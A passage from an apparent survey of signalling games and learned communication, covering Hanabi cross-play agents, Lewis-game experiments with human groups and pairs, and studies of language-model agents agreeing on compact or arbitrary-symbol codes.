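Sudhakar and colleagues tested that harder case in Hanabi. Their agent, R3D2, reads a written description of the game and uses a small language model to process the situation and the possible actions. It learned through ordinary self-play, without other-play or off-belief learning. In two-player games, separately trained copies scored about as well with each other as with themselves. With three to five players, cross-play scores fell further but stayed above 15.

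Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text helps because swapping two colours changes only a few words, so the network treats symmetrical situations alike. A version that read text but chose from the usual fixed list of actions did worse in cross-play, so describing the situation in text wasn't enough by itself. R3D2 also played better with partners trained by off-belief learning than the other self-play agents did. One version trained on two- to five-player games at once, and it tended to work better with unfamiliar partners than versions trained on a single game size.

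### Full reward without a shared reading

A perfect score between regular partners doesn't prove that they interpret the signals the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs earned full reward while interpreting the signals differently.

This can happen in the Lewis game when Alice and Bob take turns as sender. Signal 1 might mean state 1 when Alice sends it and state 2 when Bob does. Both players follow this convention, so they succeed every time. If a newcomer who uses signal 1 for state 1 as both sender and receiver replaces Bob, the newcomer understands everything Alice sends, but Alice misreads everything the newcomer sends. The new pair therefore succeeds only half the time.

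Trade Comm players can easily end up in the same position. Messages in each direction need their own code, and the reward is the same whether or not the two codes match. Identical copies of one network avoid the problem because they interpret every signal in the same way, but separate learners can reach a perfect score even if their codes differ.

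## How people and language models do in such games

People can win Trade Comm easily, but only because they already share a language. Experimenters test whether the games themselves are hard by giving people signals that mean nothing at first and paying them for understanding each other. People usually work out most of a code within a few dozen rounds when there are two equally likely states. They do much worse with three states, or when one of the two states is far more common than the other.

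### Groups of senders and receivers

In *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (1998), Blume, DeJong and colleagues had groups of six senders and six receivers play a Lewis game with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. A computer paired senders with receivers at random in each of 20 rounds, so the whole group needed a single code. A success gave both players a 70% chance of winning a dollar. After each round, everyone saw which states all the senders had faced and which signals they had sent.

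The signals were the letters A and B. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, report that pairs in 15 groups succeeded 48% of the time in the first round, 74% in the tenth and 95% in the last, when 11 groups had a perfect round.

The familiar order of letters might help people agree on a code, so the experimenters ran a second version in which each player saw a private, shuffled set of symbols. All three groups that played it succeeded every time in round 20. According to a reanalysis of the data, *Learning in Sender-Receiver Games* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 1998), players typically settled on their choices within five to seven rounds, though they had just practised for 20 rounds with A and B. Groups were also much less likely to reach a full code when they could no longer see what other senders had done.

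In another version, the receiver also had a safe act worth 400 points in either state, while the right act was worth 700 and the wrong one 0. Guessing between the two risky acts averages 350 points, so acting on a signal scores more than the safe act on average only if the receiver reads it correctly more than 57% of the time. This resembles the trap in game E, yet people reached a full code as readily as before.

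Playing safe was less tempting than in game E, where the safe action is worth 80% of the best score. The public record probably helped too. Senders kept signalling while receivers played safe, so receivers could learn the code by watching before they risked acting on it.

In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues removed the public record, so each player learned only the state, signal and act in their own pair. The groups also had six senders and six receivers, but played 60 rounds. The states and signals were symbols such as @ and %, and nobody told the players how likely each state was.

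| States | Groups | Groups that reached a code | What the others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equally likely | 4 | All, though most had a few exceptions | – |
| Two, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | 8 | 7 | Receivers chose the common state |
| Two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 8 | 4 | Receivers mostly chose the common state in three groups |
| Three, equally likely | 10 | 3 | Most did better than chance |

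Even the groups with two equally likely states succeeded only about 80% of the time in the last round. One sender kept sending the same signal in both states, although every receiver already responded differently to the two signals.

The results for unequal states fit the theory that babbling becomes more attractive as one state becomes more common. But a sender in the most unequal game met the rare state only about six times in 60 rounds, so some groups may just have needed more rounds.

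In the last ten rounds of one of the four failed groups, the receivers answered each signal with a different act, but the senders used the rare state's signal only a quarter of the times that state came up. By Bruner and colleagues' own figures, these rules succeed 92.5% of the time, compared with 90% for always choosing the common state, although they write that these players would have done better to ignore the signals. The senders could also have completed the code without any change by the receivers, by always using the rare state's signal when that state came up.

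The seven groups that failed with three states don't seem to have been stuck either. None of them settled into partial pooling, where some urn learners get stuck, and all ten groups did better in their last ten rounds than in their first ten.

### Pairs that write down their codes

In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game* (Selten and Warglien, 2007), the same two people played together for at least 60 rounds. Both saw the same list of geometrical figures, which grew during the session, and each assigned a string of letters to every figure. In each round, the computer picked a figure and made one player the sender. The pair succeeded if both players had assigned that figure the same string. Both earned the same reward for success, but the sender also paid for each letter, so this wasn't strictly a common-payoff game.

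A common code emerged in 28 of the 57 pairs whose repertoire grew to six letters, and in 5 of the 19 pairs who had only two letters and later three. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Two letters are enough in principle, because players can write longer strings, but people found it hard to invent codes that depend on a letter's position.

Pairs agreed more often when one player made most of the changes. If both players respond to a failure by adopting the other's string, they swap strings and still disagree, much as the two people in the evasion game keep moving to the same room.

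In a later session, Selten and Warglien tested 17 pairs on 36 new combinations of shape, inner mark and colour. Each combination came up only once, so nobody could learn its string by trial and error. Five pairs used a rule that built each string from parts standing for the separate features, and they averaged 635 points, compared with 211 for the other 12 pairs.

### Why people need so few rounds

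Bruner and colleagues simulated urn learners in the same 12-player setup. The learners took an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95% of the best score with two states, and 43,993 rounds with three. People reached about 80% success in 60 rounds of the two-state game. The targets differ, but people were much faster.

The human groups weren't necessarily more reliable than learning programs. In Barrett's simulations of the three-state game, only 9.6% of urn-learning pairs failed after a million rounds, while seven of the ten human groups had no full code after 60 rounds. Learning programs failed at Trade Comm after as many as 100 million episodes, but that contrast is harder to interpret because none of these human groups had to learn 12 states in each direction, with a reward only when both directions worked.

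Reasoning may not be needed to explain some of the difference in speed. In *Learning in Sender-Receiver Games*, Blume and colleagues fitted a reinforcement rule to the senders' choices. For one group with shuffled symbols, the best-fitting rule kept 38% of a signal's accumulated weight each time the same state came up again, and weighted new successes heavily. Under that rule, one success raises the chance of repeating a signal from 50% to 77%, and a second raises it to 91%. With an urn that starts with one ball per signal, the same two successes raise it to 67% and then 75%.

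A learning rule that also used other players' results fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't show how much the senders reasoned about anyone else.

People also received more information than an independent learner does. After a failure, the receivers in Bruner and colleagues' experiment saw the true state. For a program that learns only from its reward, a failure in a three-state game shows that its act was wrong, but not which of the other two acts was right.

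Finally, people already know what signals are for. Bruner and colleagues avoided the words "sender" and "receiver" but told players that one of them would send a "signal". In their simulations, urn learners had more trouble with two unequally likely states than with three equally likely ones, while people found the three-state game harder. Bruner and colleagues suggest that language users are inclined to try signalling even when ignoring the signals already earns a high payoff.

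Experimenters can shuffle symbols to remove any shared sense of which one comes first, but players will still know that different states need different signals and that their partner is trying to understand. The experiments show that people with this knowledge can often agree on meanings for new symbols, but they don't measure how long anyone would take to learn a code without it.

### Language models with ordinary words

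Language models also start with a language, and cooperative tasks are often easy for them if they can use it. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to treat a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and apply treatments, while the other had the instructions for treating each symptom. The instructions changed every round, so the agents couldn't just memorise them.

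With up to 2,000 characters of messages per round, teams of GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 agents wrote in English and succeeded in 92.1% of rounds. With only 150 characters, they generally failed when they couldn't discuss their messages between rounds. Most runs still went badly when they could, but some teams invented compact codes. One GPT 5.4 team wrote "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone at all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left. The best Opus 4.7 run succeeded in 80% of rounds, the best Sonnet 4.6 run in 43% and the best GPT 5.4 run in 33%.

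The agents could agree on these codes in English during their discussions, but Trade Comm players have no such channel. The result shows that strong models can design a code together, which is a different skill from finding one through rewards.

Two older open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, never succeeded under the 150-character limit. They succeeded in only 30.8% of rounds even with 2,000 characters, so inventing a code wasn't their only problem. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues put Llama into a team that had been using a code developed by Sonnet 4.6, its success rose with the number of earlier rounds it could read. Llama did reasonably well in some of these runs, although it had never developed a code itself. Chauhan and Bera's robots also did better when one partner already knew a code.

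Strangers who share a language can still fail to understand each other's shorthand. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment by Weber and Camerer in which pairs of people learned to identify office pictures quickly by giving them short names. One pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like their professor. When the experimenters merged two pairs, the newcomer didn't know who that was, and the merged group took longer to identify the pictures at first.

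### Language models with arbitrary symbols

There is less evidence on language models that start with meaningless symbols. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) tested one small model, gpt-5.4-mini, and ran most settings only once. They describe one closely related experiment, by Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in which language models passed a language down through several generations. The signals in that language at first stood for whole objects and later developed internal structure.

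Talebirad and colleagues' agents played 200 rounds with eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. In each round, both agents saw the same four objects, and the sender described one of them with a short string of arbitrary symbols. The receiver then picked an object, and both agents learned the right answer. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Each agent could see the last 20 rounds, and some could also keep private notes of up to 150 words. The table shows average success rates over the last 50 rounds for the three settings that the researchers ran more than once.

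| Possible signals | Runs of each kind | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.747 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.760 | 0.580 |

With eight signals, the agents did only slightly better than a pair that communicated only the object's colour would. If the sender used one signal for red objects and one for blue, and the receiver guessed among the objects of that colour, they would succeed about 49% of the time. With four signals that each covered two objects, they would succeed 79% of the time.

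Spare signals seem to help language models, as extra letters may have helped Selten and Warglien's pairs. If two objects share a signal and many other signals are unused, the sender can move one object to any of those. With exactly eight signals, the overlap leaves only one free, and the agents rarely found it. Even with notes, some senders kept giving old signals new meanings, which made the receiver's experience useless.

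A public record helped language models too. With 27 signals, agents that shared a program-compiled table of past successes scored 0.720 in the first 50 rounds. Agents that kept private notes scored 0.553, and agents that saw only the last 20 rounds scored 0.400.

The sender in these experiments had instructions to give different objects different signals and to reuse them, and the receiver had instructions to track what each signal meant, so the agents didn't have to discover that they needed a code. Both agents also received the same list of objects. Their early scores show that they didn't assign signals in list order, which would have let them play almost perfectly from the first round.

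Hayler and colleagues' language models did use a shortcut of this kind, alphabetical order, in their modified version of game E. They wrote a complete program before play began, whereas Talebirad and colleagues' agents chose one message or guess at a time, which may explain the difference. But if two copies of a model both find a code obvious, that code comes from their shared training, so a perfect score would be little evidence of how well they learn from rewards.
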